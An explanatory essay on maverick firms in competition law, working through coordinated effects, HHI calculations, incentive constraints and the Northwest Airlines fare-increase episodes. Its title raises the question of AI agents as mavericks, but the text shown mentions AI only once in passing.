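# Maverick Firms in Merger Analysis, and Whether an AI Agent Could Play the Same Part

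## What coordinated effects are and what a maverick firm is

In competition law (antitrust law, in the United States), a maverick is a firm whose incentives lead it to disrupt coordination among its rivals, or to limit how far that coordination can raise prices. The term comes from merger control, under which public authorities review proposed mergers and oppose those that would harm competition. When a company wants to buy a maverick, the authority mainly worries that the remaining firms will find it easier to keep prices high together. Economists call this kind of harm a coordinated effect.

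### Merger review as a forecast

An authority usually judges a merger before it happens. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, prohibits an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Since 1976, companies have had to notify the federal agencies of many mergers before completing them. Kobayashi and Muris, writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), add that few disputes end in a court judgment because, in the large majority of mergers the government opposed, the companies either gave up or agreed to sell some assets.

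The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (2010) described most merger analysis as "necessarily predictive" in their merger guidelines. Officials compare what will probably happen with the merger to what will probably happen without it. Since nobody can observe either future, a case depends on explaining why firms would behave differently after the merger. This is fairly simple when one company raises its own prices, but harder when several companies raise prices together without ever speaking to one another.

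### Cartels and tacit coordination

A cartel is a group of competitors that expressly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes such agreements illegal in the United States, and the Department of Justice prosecutes them as crimes, but it often takes a long time to find them. *Oligopoly Coordination, Economic Analysis, and the Prophylactic Role of Horizontal Merger Enforcement* (Baker and Farrell, 2020) cites a study in which the average cartel lasted about eight years, even though enforcers had cut many short.

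Tacit coordination can produce a similar price without any agreement. Suppose a town has five petrol stations, each with its prices on a roadside sign. One morning, the owner of the largest station raises her price by three cents. Any of the other four owners could leave his price alone and collect the drivers she loses. But he knows that she would notice by noon and drop back, returning everyone to the old price. If this reasoning persuades all four to match her increase, the price rises by three cents across the town without the owners having spoken to each other.

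Ordover (2007), in *Coordinated Effects in Merger Analysis*, separates two problems that the owners must overcome. The first is the incentive problem. Each owner has to find it worthwhile to keep the high price even though undercutting it (a deviation) would bring a quick gain. The prospect of punishment restrains her. The punishment is whatever the others do once they notice, which is often just a return to competitive pricing. Economists write this as an inequality between the profit from going along and the profit from deviating and then being punished. The second is the coordination problem. The owners may all want higher prices but disagree about which price, or about whether a discount on a slow Tuesday counts as cheating, and they have to settle this by observing what they can of each other's behaviour.

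There is evidence that firms can coordinate without an agreement. Baker and Farrell describe an urban petrol market in which the dominant firms, after years of trying, used price leadership to raise prices up to 15 per cent above the uncoordinated level. They also cite a study of American beer which found that a 2008 joint venture between Miller and Coors let the major brewers coordinate and raised prices by six to eight per cent. Secret cartels could in principle explain some findings of this sort. Baker and Farrell suspect that coordination without an agreement is the likelier explanation, but they present this as their judgement, not as something the studies established.

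Tacit coordination is hard to prosecute because Section 1 requires an agreement. The petrol station owner who reads a rival's sign and sets her own price has not agreed to anything, and it is difficult to see what a court could order her to do instead, since she cannot realistically ignore what she has seen. Baker and Farrell quote the antitrust scholar Donald Turner, who observed decades ago that a seller in a market with few rivals knows they will "inevitably react" to a price cut. Firms can therefore end up with high prices by anticipating ordinary business responses, without any scheme to punish anyone.

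This leaves merger control as the main safeguard. Under the Clayton Act, an authority can oppose a merger that would make coordination more likely or more effective, whether or not the coordination itself would be illegal. In 1992 the US agencies replaced "collusion" in their guidelines with "coordinated interaction" to show that their concern extended to tacit collusion, as they explained in their press release, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Issue Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (1992).

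Economists disagree about how large the problem is. Scholars of the Chicago school, who brought a more sceptical economics into antitrust from the 1970s, argued that markets with few sellers usually perform competitively unless the sellers expressly collude, and that express collusion is rare. Baker and Farrell reply that the economic literature supports neither claim. Ordover takes a position between them. He calls the empirical case that fewer firms means more coordination "quite weak", but thinks a regulator can reasonably worry once the number falls to four, three or two. He also warns against relying on theory alone, because the standard model implies that more than 100 identical and reasonably patient firms could sustain the monopoly price, which he considers plainly unreasonable. An authority can therefore use the number of firms to decide which mergers to examine, but it needs other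 evidence to judge whether coordination would follow.

### Unilateral and coordinated effects in one town

In this example, the five stations, A, B, C, D and E, have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of petrol sales. C and D are across the road from each other. E is a discount station on the edge of town.

Suppose first that C's owner buys D. Before the deal, if he raised the price at C, he would lose many of his customers to D. Now he keeps the money they spend at D, so raising the price at C may be profitable even if A, B and E change nothing. This is a unilateral effect (EU texts say "non-coordinated effect"). The other owners may react later. In the model that Ordover describes for differentiated products, they also raise their prices somewhat because they face less competitive pressure, and the market settles at a price between the old one and the monopoly level. But each owner still sets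 the price that is best for her given the others' prices, and none avoids a price cut for fear of how the others would respond.

Suppose instead that A's owner buys E. Few of A's customers regard E as their next choice, so the gain from recapturing them is small. But E's owner has never followed A's Monday increases, and each time the other stations have come back down within days. Once A's owner controls E, the next increase holds. B, C and D also charge more, although none of them was part of the merger and each would have lost money by raising its price alone. The 1992 Horizontal Merger Guidelines, issued by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, define coordinated interaction in the same terms, as actions that are profitable for each firm "only as a result of the accommodating reactions of the others". A single merger can cause both kinds of harm.

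Authorities commonly begin with a measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. For the town before any merger:

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250.

If C buys D, 35² = 1,225 replaces the two squares 400 and 225, and the index rises to 2,850. If A buys E, 40² = 1,600 replaces 900 and 100, and the index also rises to 2,850. Under the 1992 guidelines, a market above 1,800 was highly concentrated, and the agencies presumed harm from a merger that raised the index by more than 100 points in such a market. Both deals raise it by 600 points, far above that threshold. The Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines* (1982) equated an HHI of 1,800 with roughly six firms of equal size.

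The index is the same for both deals, though they would do harm in quite different ways. It would also be the same if E's owner promptly matched every price increase. Anyone who thinks the A–E deal is worse because of how E behaves therefore needs a concept other than market share.

### Where the idea came from

Under its *1968 Merger Guidelines*, the US Department of Justice would ordinarily challenge some mergers even below its market-share thresholds, including the purchase of a "particularly 'disturbing,' 'disruptive,' or otherwise unusually competitive" firm. The 1982 guidelines kept this idea and added a sensible check. Before relying on it, the Department would ask whether the loss of one disruptive firm could plausibly make the particular market perform worse.

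Kwoka (1989) later modelled the maverick in *The private profitability of horizontal mergers with non-Cournot and Maverick behavior*. At the time, economists often described a firm by its "conjectural variation", roughly its belief about how rivals will change their output when it changes its own. Kwoka represented the maverick as a firm with a different conjectural variation from the rest, meaning that it used its assets more aggressively, and showed that a merger which eliminates such a firm can lead to greater cooperation throughout the market. The model's weakness is that it assumes the aggressive behaviour without explaining it, as Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel (2020) acknowledge in *Endogenous Maverick Behavior*.

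The 1992 guidelines introduced the term "maverick" for firms with "a greater economic incentive to deviate from the terms of coordination" than most of their rivals. The agencies gave the example of a firm with plenty of spare capacity in a market where its rivals are running close to full. Such a firm can win many new sales by cutting its price, while giving up margin on relatively few existing ones. The same guidelines were the first to set out how a merger might cause unilateral effects, so the modern distinction between coordinated and unilateral effects dates, as official US policy, from this document.

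Meanwhile the courts were relying less on market shares to judge mergers, as Baker and Shapiro (2007) describe in *Reinvigorating Horizontal Merger Enforcement*. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) the Supreme Court held that a merger producing an undue market share and a significant rise in concentration was presumptively unlawful, a rule lawyers call the structural presumption. Three years later, in *Von's Grocery*, the Court stopped two Los Angeles grocery chains from merging although they had only 7.5 per cent of sales between them. Economists objected that firms in concentrated markets might earn high profits because they had low costs, and that tacit collusion was not inevitable even among a few sellers. In *General Dynamics* (1974) the Court let the merging companies rebut the presumption by showing that past coal sales overstated one firm's future strength. In *Baker Hughes* (1990)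 a federal appeals court treated concentration as merely "a convenient starting point" for a wider inquiry. Baker and Shapiro regard much of this change as an improvement but think that some courts went too far.

If concentration was no longer enough to win a case, the agencies needed another way to show that a merger would worsen coordination. Baker (2002), in *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, proposed to rebuild the analysis around the maverick. On his account, coordination is often incomplete, the maverick is the firm that constrains the price, and a merger should be judged by its effect on that firm. He would keep the structural presumption for cases where nobody can identify the maverick or work out how the merger changes its incentives. Simple arithmetic suggests why that is reasonable. If one firm in a market of five is an unidentified maverick, a merger between two firms picked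 at random involves it with probability 2/5. With ten firms, the probability is 1/5. Merging firms don't pick each other at random, but the risk of removing the maverick by accident does rise as the number of firms falls.

### Three meanings of one word

People use "maverick" in at least three different senses, and example prices help to distinguish them. Suppose petrol would sell for 1.50 a litre if the five stations competed fully, and for 1.80 if one company owned them all.

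A maverick may block coordination altogether. While E is independent, no increase from the price of 1.50 lasts, but without E the other owners can reach 1.70. Loertscher and Marx used the word in this sense in a 2018 paper on suppliers bidding for contracts. Kwoka and colleagues summarise their maverick as a firm whose presence makes coordination unprofitable for a group of suppliers and whose absence makes it rational.

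Coordination may instead already work, with the maverick limiting how high the price can go. E's owner follows increases up to 1.60. Above that she would earn more by undercutting, and the others know it, so they stop at 1.60. Baker describes the maverick this way. So does Ordover, who says that economists often give the name to the most impatient firm because it constrains how high a price the industry can maintain. If A buys E and its owner stops resisting, the price rises until the next most reluctant owner refuses to follow, which may be below 1.80. If that happens at 1.62, drivers pay two cents a litre more, and if it happens at 1.75 they pay fifteen cents more. To estimate the harm, an authority has to know something about the second most reluctant firm as well as the first.

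"Maverick" is also used more loosely to mean a vigorous competitor. For example, E might charge low prices and be well run, while the other four firms compete hard with it and with each other, and nothing suggests that they would stop if E were gone. Losing E might still raise prices, but that would be a unilateral effect, and the authority should prove it as one. This looser usage is common enough that some classifications give it a separate category. *Horizontal Mergers* (Collins, 2014), a set of lecture slides from Yale Law School, lists the elimination of mavericks as a separate topic alongside coordinated and unilateral effects.

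The different meanings of "maverick" are easy to confuse because the most striking evidence often fits all of them. Southwest Airlines is probably the most famous maverick. Kwoka and colleagues cite an estimate that its presence on a route in 2009–2010 lowered the established airlines' prices by about 27 per cent on average. But we can't tell from that estimate alone whether Southwest was breaking up coordination among the older airlines, holding down a price they had already coordinated, or simply competing with them at lower cost.

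In the 1992 guidelines, the agencies combined the first two meanings when they wrote that mavericks may have "prevented or limited" coordination, but the two require different evidence. An authority can look for current coordination if it claims that a maverick limits it, but not if it claims that the maverick prevents it, because then there would be none to find. *Are we there yet* (2025), an article on coordinated effects in US merger cases, reports that judges have been sceptical of such claims when there was no sign of coordination before the merger. It may therefore be hardest to prove a maverick's importance when losing it would do the most damage.

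### Why the label needs a mechanism

Kwoka and colleagues collect several cases in which officials or companies used the word "maverick" without saying how the firm disrupts coordination. The Department of Justice opposed AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile partly because T-Mobile was a maverick. It later allowed T-Mobile to merge with Sprint, partly on the claim that a third company, Dish, would become the maverick after acquiring assets from the deal, but it did not explain how Dish would take over that role. The Department resisted the merger of US Airways and American Airlines partly because US Airways undercut its rivals on connecting flights, but a few years earlier it had let Southwest buy AirTran, another low-cost airline, without expressing concern. Heinz and Beech-Nut argued that merging would help them act like a maverick in baby food, though neither was known as one.

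Some critics have concluded that competition authorities should drop the maverick concept. Kwoka and colleagues think the problem is the lack of a theory, and that the usual checklist of traits (low costs, spare capacity, an ability to expand in secret) does not supply one. They point out that every industry has a firm with the lowest costs, but not all have a recognised maverick.

An authority could be stricter by applying Ordover's general standard for coordinated-effects cases. He wants the authority to explain what the firms would coordinate on, how they would get there without talking, how they would notice cheating, and how they would respond to it. In a maverick case, the authority must also explain which of these steps fails because of the firm, and why it would stop failing after the merger. In the petrol town, the answer might be that half of E's pumps stand idle, so its owner gains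 more by attracting new drivers than she loses by charging her few existing customers less. After the merger, A's owner would control those pumps, but he would have to weigh that gain against lower prices on the 30 per cent of the town's petrol that he already sells. An official can check each part of this explanation with sales records and a visit to the forecourt, but cannot do the same for the statement that E has always been an aggressive competitor.

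## How one firm's incentives can prevent or limit coordination

Economists express the incentive problem as an inequality called the incentive constraint. With a few numbers, one can use it to work out which firm will refuse to coordinate and which merger would end its refusal.

### The incentive constraint

In every period, each seller can charge the coordinated price or undercut it. A seller earns a profit of G in each period it charges the coordinated price, while undercutting earns it D once and then P in each later period, when the other sellers punish it.

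A firm values later profits less than immediate ones. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one euro received next period. According to *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, a firm that can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate R per period has δ = 1/(1 + R). A discount factor of 0.8 therefore corresponds to an interest rate of 25 per cent.

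A profit of G in every period is worth G + δG + δ²G + … = G/(1 − δ) today, which is five times G when δ is 0.8. The punishment starts one period later, so its profits are worth δP/(1 − δ). The seller therefore goes along if

G/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ).

This rearranges to D − G ≤ δ(G − P)/(1 − δ). The extra profit from cheating once must be no larger than the discounted value of the later profits the firm loses by cheating.

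The threat also has to be credible: the other firms must want to carry it out when the time comes. A return to ordinary competition meets this condition because each firm is then charging the price that suits it best, given what the others charge. A harsher punishment, such as selling below cost for a while, needs some later reward to make it worthwhile for the firms that carry it out.

Each firm will coordinate only if it expects to earn more that way than by cheating, and coordination among all of them fails if this condition fails for even one firm. That firm may never have to cheat. Ordover notes that rivals who understand its incentives will not raise their prices, because they would lose customers to it.

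### Three sellers and two possible mergers

Three sellers make the same product at a cost of 4 per unit. Buyers take 100 units per period at any price up to 10. If the sellers coordinate on a price of 10, they earn 600 between them each period, and a seller with market share s earns 600s. A seller that charges slightly less than 10 takes all 100 units and earns almost 600, but only once. After that the price falls to 4 and nobody makes a profit. The constraint becomes

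600s/(1 − δ) ≥ 600, or s ≥ 1 − δ.

The 600 cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on the size of the market or the level of the price. Settling for a price of 7 would not win over a reluctant firm, because its temptation and its future reward would both fall by half. Coordination in this market either fails completely or works at any price up to 10. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that this all-or-nothing result is specific to the simplest model.

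Let δ be 0.8, so that a firm needs a share of at least 20 per cent to coordinate, and let the shares be 45, 45 and 10 per cent. Each large firm would earn 270 per period by coordinating, which is worth 1,350 today, compared with 600 from undercutting. The small firm would earn 60 per period by coordinating, which is worth only 300 today, and could also earn 600 by undercutting. It therefore refuses to coordinate, and because the others expect this, the price stays at 4.

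| | Shares (per cent) | HHI | Smallest share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 45, 45, 10 | 4,150 | 10 | 4 |
| A large firm buys the small one | 55, 45 | 5,050 | 45 | 10 |
| The two large firms merge | 90, 10 | 8,200 | 10 | 4 |

The first merger raises the HHI by 900 points. Both remaining firms then have far more than the 20 per cent share they need, so coordination becomes stable and the price can rise from 4 to 10. The second merger raises the HHI by 4,050 points, but the small firm still has only 10 per cent and still refuses to coordinate. An authority that ranked the mergers by concentration would wrongly treat the second as the greater risk of coordination.

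### What the small firm must be able to do

The second merger looks harmless only because the example lets the small firm expand immediately from 10 units to 100, which most small firms can't do. Suppose it can supply at most K units, while each large firm can still serve the whole market. Undercutting now earns it 6K once, and coordinating is still worth 300, so it refuses to coordinate only if K is more than 50, which is five times the 10 units it normally sells. With capacity for 15 units, it would coordinate whatever its reputation.

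The small firm's capacity limit matters even more when the two large firms merge. If the small firm can supply 60 units, its threat is enough to block coordination before the merger. After the merger, however, the merged firm can let it sell those 60 units and charge the remaining buyers 10, earning 240 per period without anyone's cooperation. Because of this large unilateral effect, which doesn't depend on coordination, the HHI was a better guide to the second merger than the three-seller example suggested.

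Differences in capacity can also make the largest firm the one most reluctant to coordinate. Ivaldi and colleagues describe two firms, neither of which can serve the whole market. The firm with more capacity gains more by undercutting, because it has more to sell, and has less to fear from retaliation, because its rival can take few of its customers. If the two divide sales in proportion to capacity, they are equally tempted to undercut, and coordination requires δ to be at least the larger firm's fraction of total capacity. A maverick is therefore better defined by how many extra sales it could make relative to its current sales than by a small market share.

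The example also depends on the seller being rather impatient. At ordinary interest rates, a firm whose rivals respond within a month has a δ of more than 0.99, and by the formula even a firm with 1 per cent of the market would coordinate. Ivaldi and colleagues show, however, that if an outsider's innovation has probability ρ of wiping out the existing firms in each period, those firms behave as though their discount factor were (1 − ρ)δ. This equals 0.8 with yearly contracts, an interest rate of 8 per cent and a yearly risk of about 14 per cent. Slow detection also raises the share a firm needs before it will coordinate. If the other sellers need two periods to notice a price cut and respond, that share rises from 1 − δ to 1 − δ², or from 20 to 36 per cent. An authority that calls a small firm a maverick should therefore be able to explain why rivals couldn't answer its price cuts quickly,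 or why it cares little about the future.

### A seller with lower costs

The three sellers had the same costs, which leaves their unequal shares unexplained. Ivaldi and colleagues suspect that sellers with unequal shares usually also differ in their costs or products, and they regard those differences as the real obstacle to coordination.

Return to unlimited capacity and let one seller have a unit cost of c, below the others' 4. A price war no longer reduces its profit to zero. It can charge just under 4, sell all 100 units and make 100(4 − c) per period for as long as the war lasts. Putting this into the constraint gives the share it needs:

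s ≥ (1 − δ) + δ(4 − c)/(10 − c).

At c = 4 the second term is zero and the required share is 20 per cent, as before. At c = 2 the required share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/8 = 0.4, or 40 per cent. Undercutting then earns the firm 800 at once and 200 per period afterwards, which is worth another 800, for a total of 1,600. Coordinating earns 800s per period, worth 4,000s, which also equals 1,600 when s is 0.4. At c = 0 the required share is 52 per cent, so a seller whose costs keep falling, as an AI agent's might, needs an ever larger share to keep coordinating.

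A low-cost firm with a third of the market would refuse to coordinate here, although an ordinary firm of that size would agree. Ivaldi and colleagues therefore suggest that a maverick can be understood as a firm with a drastically different cost structure. They add that the authority should find out where the difference comes from and whether it will last, because the firm would stop being a maverick once it lost its cost advantage.

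The extra 20 percentage points depend on how the rivals punish. Miklós-Thal (2008), in *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry*, showed that rivals can in theory punish much more harshly than by letting the price fall to 4. If the firm with a cost of 2 deviates, one rival responds by posting a price of 2. The low-cost firm keeps all the buyers but earns nothing, because it would lose them if it charged more. The rival's price is below its own cost, but it loses nothing because it makes no sales. This brings P back to zero, so the low-cost firm needs only 20 per cent, like every other firm.

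Firms might not do this in practice, since the rival would be offering to sell at a loss while expecting nobody to buy. Miklós-Thal concedes that some readers may find this unattractive, but replies that several rivals could take turns, or that a temporary punishment followed by renewed coordination could have the same effect. These schemes are mathematically consistent, but firms that never speak would have to arrive at them by watching one another's prices. Ordover observes that even a plain return to competition may mean different things to different firms. The 40 per cent figure is therefore more plausible for tacit coordination than for an organised cartel.

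### A cap on the price

In the cases described so far, the reluctant firm has stopped coordination altogether. A maverick can also take part in coordination and hold the price down, even when no firm has any chance to cheat.

If buyers take 10(10 − p) units at price p and each firm's share of sales is fixed, a firm with unit cost c earns its share of 10(p − c)(10 − p), which is greatest at p = (10 + c)/2. Firms with a cost of 4 therefore prefer a price of 7, while a firm with a cost of 2 prefers 6 because it makes more profit on each extra unit.

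Now suppose that every firm immediately matches the lowest price. The low-cost firm has a quarter of the market. It earns 37.5 by selling 7.5 units at a price of 7, and 40 by selling 10 units at 6. It therefore cuts to 6, knowing that the others will follow and that it will take no customers from them. The others each earn about 11 per cent less than they would at 7, but any one of them that goes back to 7 alone sells nothing. The price stays at 6, above the competitive price of about 4 and below the price most firms want.

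This example also has a weakness. The other firms will not match a price below their cost, so the low-cost firm could charge just under 4, serve all 60 units of demand and earn about 120, three times what it makes at 6. The cap applies only if something prevents this. If the firm can supply no more than 15 units, for example, undercutting earns it only about 30, and it does better charging 6 along with the others. Unlimited capacity therefore helps a small firm block coordination, but also makes it less plausible that a low-cost firm would cooperate.

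The incentive constraint can also cap the price when the market is less uniform than in the three-seller example. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that when demand is temporarily high, a firm gains more by cheating today but loses no more in the future, so firms may have to settle for a lower price in busy periods. If the sellers with a cost of 4 instead have shares of 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent, all three accept a price of 10 in a normal period. In one exceptional period, buyers want 200 units. By undercutting a coordinated price of p, the smallest firm would gain an extra 150(p − 4) now but lose future profits worth 600, so it goes along only if p is 8 or less. The larger firms have more to lose and would stick to a price of 10. The smallest firm's constraint alone therefore sets the busy-period price at 8.

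### Baker's argument

Baker thinks coordination is usually incomplete, so he built his account of coordinated effects on markets where one firm caps the price. Firms that differ in costs, capacity or patience want different prices, and without an agreement they have no easy way to compensate those that prefer less coordination. They end up at the highest price that the most reluctant firm, the maverick, will tolerate, so its incentives determine how far coordination goes.

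If he is right, a change that affects the other firms may not move the price. In the busy period, the two larger sellers could become more patient or merge with each other, and the price would still be 8. If one of them bought the smallest seller, the price would rise to 10, because the remaining 37.5 per cent firm is content with that. *The Role of the Maverick Firm Concept in European Commission Merger Decisions* (Bromfield and Olczak, 2018) points out the same distinction in Baker's article. A maverick outside the merger may continue to constrain its rivals and so prevent the merger from doing harm.

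The argument gives an authority a reason to study one firm instead of the industry's general tendency to coordinate. But the authority needs strong evidence of which constraint is binding, because small differences can determine that. If three sellers have shares of 37, 31.5 and 31.5 per cent, the two smaller ones would both hold down the price in the busy period, and if one of them bought the largest, the other would continue to do so. *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review* takes a related approach, asking whether each firm in a group would do at least as well by joining a scheme to divide the market.

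Not all coordination fits the incentive constraint. In later work, Baker and Farrell call coordination "purposive" when firms share an understanding and deter cheating, and "nonpurposive" when they merely anticipate one another's ordinary reactions. The busy-period example is purposive, but in the price-matching example the low-cost firm holds the price at 6 without any firm needing to threaten another. Baker and Farrell expect greater concentration to strengthen both kinds of coordination, and they support a presumption against mergers that increase concentration substantially. The merger of the two 45 per cent firms is in tension with this view, because it left the price at 4 in the model. But that result required the remaining rival to be able to serve the entire market, so an authority would be unwise to drop the presumption because of the maverick model alone.

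### Could the others buy the maverick off?

In the three-seller example, the small firm refused to coordinate because it had 10 per cent of the market and needed 20. The obvious response is for each large firm to give up five percentage points, making the shares 40, 40 and 20. The small firm's profit from coordinating then rises to 120 per period, worth 600, which is exactly what it could make by cheating. Each large firm earns 240 per period instead of nothing. It is hard to see why the large firms would forgo raising the price from 4 to 10 just to keep ten points of market share between them.

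The same bargain works for an impatient firm. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two patient firms with discount factor δ and a maverick with a lower one, δ′. The patient firms each need a market share of 1 − δ, so they can offer the maverick as much as 2δ − 1. If δ = 0.8, they can offer 60 per cent of the market, and the maverick turns it down only if δ′ is below 0.4, meaning that it values a euro next period at less than 40 cents today.

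*Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* generalizes the point to n firms that differ only in patience. Coordination at any profitable price is possible if their average discount factor exceeds (n − 1)/n, and impossible if it falls below that. This is because a firm with discount factor δᵢ needs a market share of at least 1 − δᵢ, and these minimum shares must add up to no more than 1. For three firms, the average must be at least two-thirds, which is exactly the average of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. On this view, an impatient firm does not by itself prevent coordination, because its rivals can offset its impatience by giving up customers to it.

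A low-cost firm makes coordination harder to sustain. If one firm has a cost of 2 and the other two have costs of 4, the minimum shares in the earlier example add up to 3(1 − δ) + δ/4. This total is no more than the whole market only if δ is at least about 0.73, compared with 0.67 when costs are equal. Between those two values, the low-cost firm prevents coordination, and no division of the market will persuade it to cooperate as long as the punishment is a return to competition. Above 0.73, the others can secure its cooperation too with a large enough market share.

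Miklós-Thal finds that when firms can pay one another, differences in cost generally make collusion easier, because the efficient firm can produce more and compensate the others for staying idle. She mentions the worldwide cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive, in which members that sold more than their allotment had to compensate the rest through sales between the companies.

But the lysine producers ran an illegal cartel and could negotiate. The best reply to the objection is Ordover's distinction between the incentive problem and the coordination problem. The calculations above show that an acceptable division of the market exists, but not how three firms would find it without communicating. Ordover remarks that two firms may agree that dividing a market beats competing over it and still have "diametrically different opinions" on how to divide it. Here, each large firm would like the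 other to give up all ten points, and the small firm has every reason to hold out for 25. While the small firm is growing from 10 per cent to 20, it also looks exactly like a firm that is cheating, so its rivals may start a price war halfway through the concession.

The reply has merit, though it rests partly on intuition. Ivaldi and colleagues themselves write that firms "may tacitly grant a larger share" to a low-cost rival, and they admit that economic theory explains little about how firms settle on one outcome among many. Such a concession seems more likely in a market with two or three firms, stable demand and an obvious way to split customers, such as by region. It seems much less likely where firms win customers one contract at a time and see only part of what their rivals are doing.

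The maverick's share may also grow without anyone offering it anything. Kwoka and colleagues model a small low-cost firm that enters a market with one large, higher-cost firm. The small firm can sell only as much as its capacity allows, and the large firm chooses its output based on the remaining demand. While the small firm has little capacity, it does better by independently selling all it can produce. As it expands, its own output pushes down the price it receives, and at some size it does better by cooperating.

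The price cap example illustrates this. Demand is 10(10 − p), the small firm's cost is 2 and the large firm's is 4. With capacity for 10 units, the small firm earns 45 by acting independently, at a price of 6.50. Under coordination the price would be 7, and the two firms would divide their joint profit of 110 in proportion to output. The small firm would get about 37, so it stays independent. With capacity for 20 units, it earns 80 independently and about 87 by cooperating, so it cooperates and stops being a maverick.

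This result depends mostly on the profit-sharing rule. At a price of 7, the small firm earns a profit of 50 on its own 10 units. To end up with 37, it has to hand about 13 to the large firm, which would otherwise lose by cutting its output to raise the price. If each firm kept the profit on its own sales, the small firm would welcome the higher price at any size, and the large firm would refuse instead. Two companies that never speak have no obvious way to make such a transfer, so the difficulty of bargaining in silence applies to this model as well.

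## Identifying the maverick from evidence

An official looking for a maverick should first check whether the sellers in the market could coordinate without their most aggressive rival. If they could not, perhaps because they learn of price cuts too late, then losing that rival cannot produce a coordinated effect. If coordination looks feasible, the official works out what each seller would gain and lose by refusing to take part. She then looks for conduct that confirms a seller's reason to refuse. Conduct comes last because nearly every seller has cut a price at some point, and anyone who starts from the price cut can usually think of a reason for it afterwards.

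When the claim is that a maverick has prevented coordination altogether, evidence for the first step can come from failed attempts to coordinate. In the petrol town, A's Monday increases collapsed within days whenever E's owner stayed out. That pattern suggests that the other four owners want a higher price, can signal it without talking, and find out within days who has stayed out.

### Baker's three routes to the maverick

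Baker proposed three ways to find the firm that constrains the other firms. Bromfield's doctoral thesis, *Maverick Firms and Merger Policy* (2015), lists them as revealed preferences, natural experiments and a priori factors.

Revealed preference means inferring a firm's incentives from what it does. Kwoka and colleagues describe it as noting which firms start price cuts or refuse to follow increases. Bromfield's example, a firm that consistently charges less than the norm, is looser. A station that is always three cents cheaper than the others, and raises its price whenever they do, fits that example but doesn't restrain their prices. The useful evidence is that E's owner refused an increase and the others then withdrew theirs. If they had kept the higher price and let her have the extra customers, her refusal would have shown only that she preferred a low price.

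A natural experiment is an event that changes one firm's incentives and leaves the others' alone. In the price-cap example, a firm with a cost of 2 holds the price at 6, and its rivals have costs of 4. If the low-cost firm's cost rises to 3, its preferred price rises to 6.50, and the market price rises with it even though the rivals' costs haven't changed. If one rival's cost rises from 4 to 5 instead, the price stays at 6, because that rival still does better by matching the price than by losing its customers. An official who finds both patterns in the price records has good evidence of which firm is holding the price down.

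The same method can identify a firm that blocks coordination entirely. In the three-seller example, the small firm refused to coordinate if it could supply more than 50 units. If a fire cut its capacity from 60 units to 40, it would start coordinating and the price would jump from 4 to 10, even though the two large firms had enough spare capacity to supply the missing units. If they had been at full capacity, the fire would have raised the price through scarcity, and the official would have learned nothing about coordination. She also has to allow for ordinary competition, in which a rival's higher costs let every firm charge slightly more. She could do that by comparing the event with a similar one at another firm of about the same size.

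The third route looks for features that predict refusal. New Zealand's merger guidelines, as Kwoka and colleagues summarise them, list low costs or excess capacity, especially at a firm with a small share, and a different business model, along with a history of aggressive pricing or innovation. The incentive constraint helps to decide how much each feature should count:

- **Low cost** matters if the gap is wide and likely to last. In the earlier example, a cost of 2 instead of 4 doubled the market share that a firm needed before it would coordinate.
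- **Spare capacity** matters in proportion to current sales, as in the three-seller example.
- **A small share** makes a price cut cheap, because the firm gives up margin on few existing sales. It may also make the cut harder for rivals to notice.
- **A different business model** can make a low price worthwhile for reasons outside the market. A supermarket may sell petrol cheaply to bring in shoppers.
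- **Plans to grow** raise the value of a customer won today relative to the margin lost in winning him.

Bromfield reports an argument by the economist Dennis Carlton that authorities should give special treatment only to firms whose economic circumstances make them mavericks, not to those whose managers like competing. This seems sensible for a forecast, since a new chief executive can change a firm's preferences much faster than its cost structure. Bromfield and Olczak found that when the European Commission concluded that a firm was a maverick, it usually relied on a recent rise in the firm's market share. This evidence can mislead, because a firm can gain share by improving its product without disturbing its rivals' pricing.

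According to Bromfield, authorities typically take this third route. It is the least demanding of the three but also the weakest when used alone, because many firms have one of these features and still coordinate with their rivals. It works better for choosing candidates, which officials can then test against conduct and natural experiments.

### The airline example

Baker illustrated his approach with an extended example from the US passenger airline industry. Press reports and later research on the industry provide the evidence needed to carry out the steps in order, with Northwest Airlines as the candidate maverick.

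The official first asks whether the airlines could coordinate. The Los Angeles Times' *Leisure Fare Hike Collapses* describes one attempt. American Airlines raised its discounted fares by $10 each way late on a Thursday. Continental, Delta and US Airways followed, and America West raised some fares. Northwest and United refused, so American withdrew its increase on Sunday and the others withdrew theirs on Monday. The airlines had one simple action to coordinate on, could see each other's fares at once, and could reverse course within four days. According to Baker and Farrell, the Justice Department also concluded from company documents and testimony that major airlines with overlapping networks respond to a rival's price change on several routes, which discourages the rival from competing.

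Next, the official needs to find out why Northwest refused. She would compare its costs with those of the other large airlines, count its empty seats, and check whether it depended more on leisure travellers than they did, since leisure travellers switch airlines over small differences in fare. This is the hardest step to do from the public record. In 1998 the publisher of a fares newsletter told the newspaper that he didn't think Northwest knew what it was doing. An official who couldn't explain the refusals either could not say whether they would continue.

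The evidence of conduct is much better. By August 1998 Northwest had single-handedly defeated six attempts that year to raise fares across the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Northwest Does Flip-Flop, Rescinds Hike* (1998). It then gave in and raised its leisure fares by 4 per cent, as did all the other major airlines, but withdrew the increase a day later. Four years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Northwest Spoiling Bids to Hike Air Fares* reported that several airlines had raised leisure fares by $20 per round trip and rolled them back for the fourth time since April, after Northwest refused to match.

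The most informative day in this record is the Tuesday in 1998 when Northwest briefly went along and no other major airline held out. That suggests Northwest was the binding constraint in 1998, though a single day is weak evidence. United refused on another occasion, which could mean that there were two mavericks, that United was the real one, or that United's position changed after 1998.

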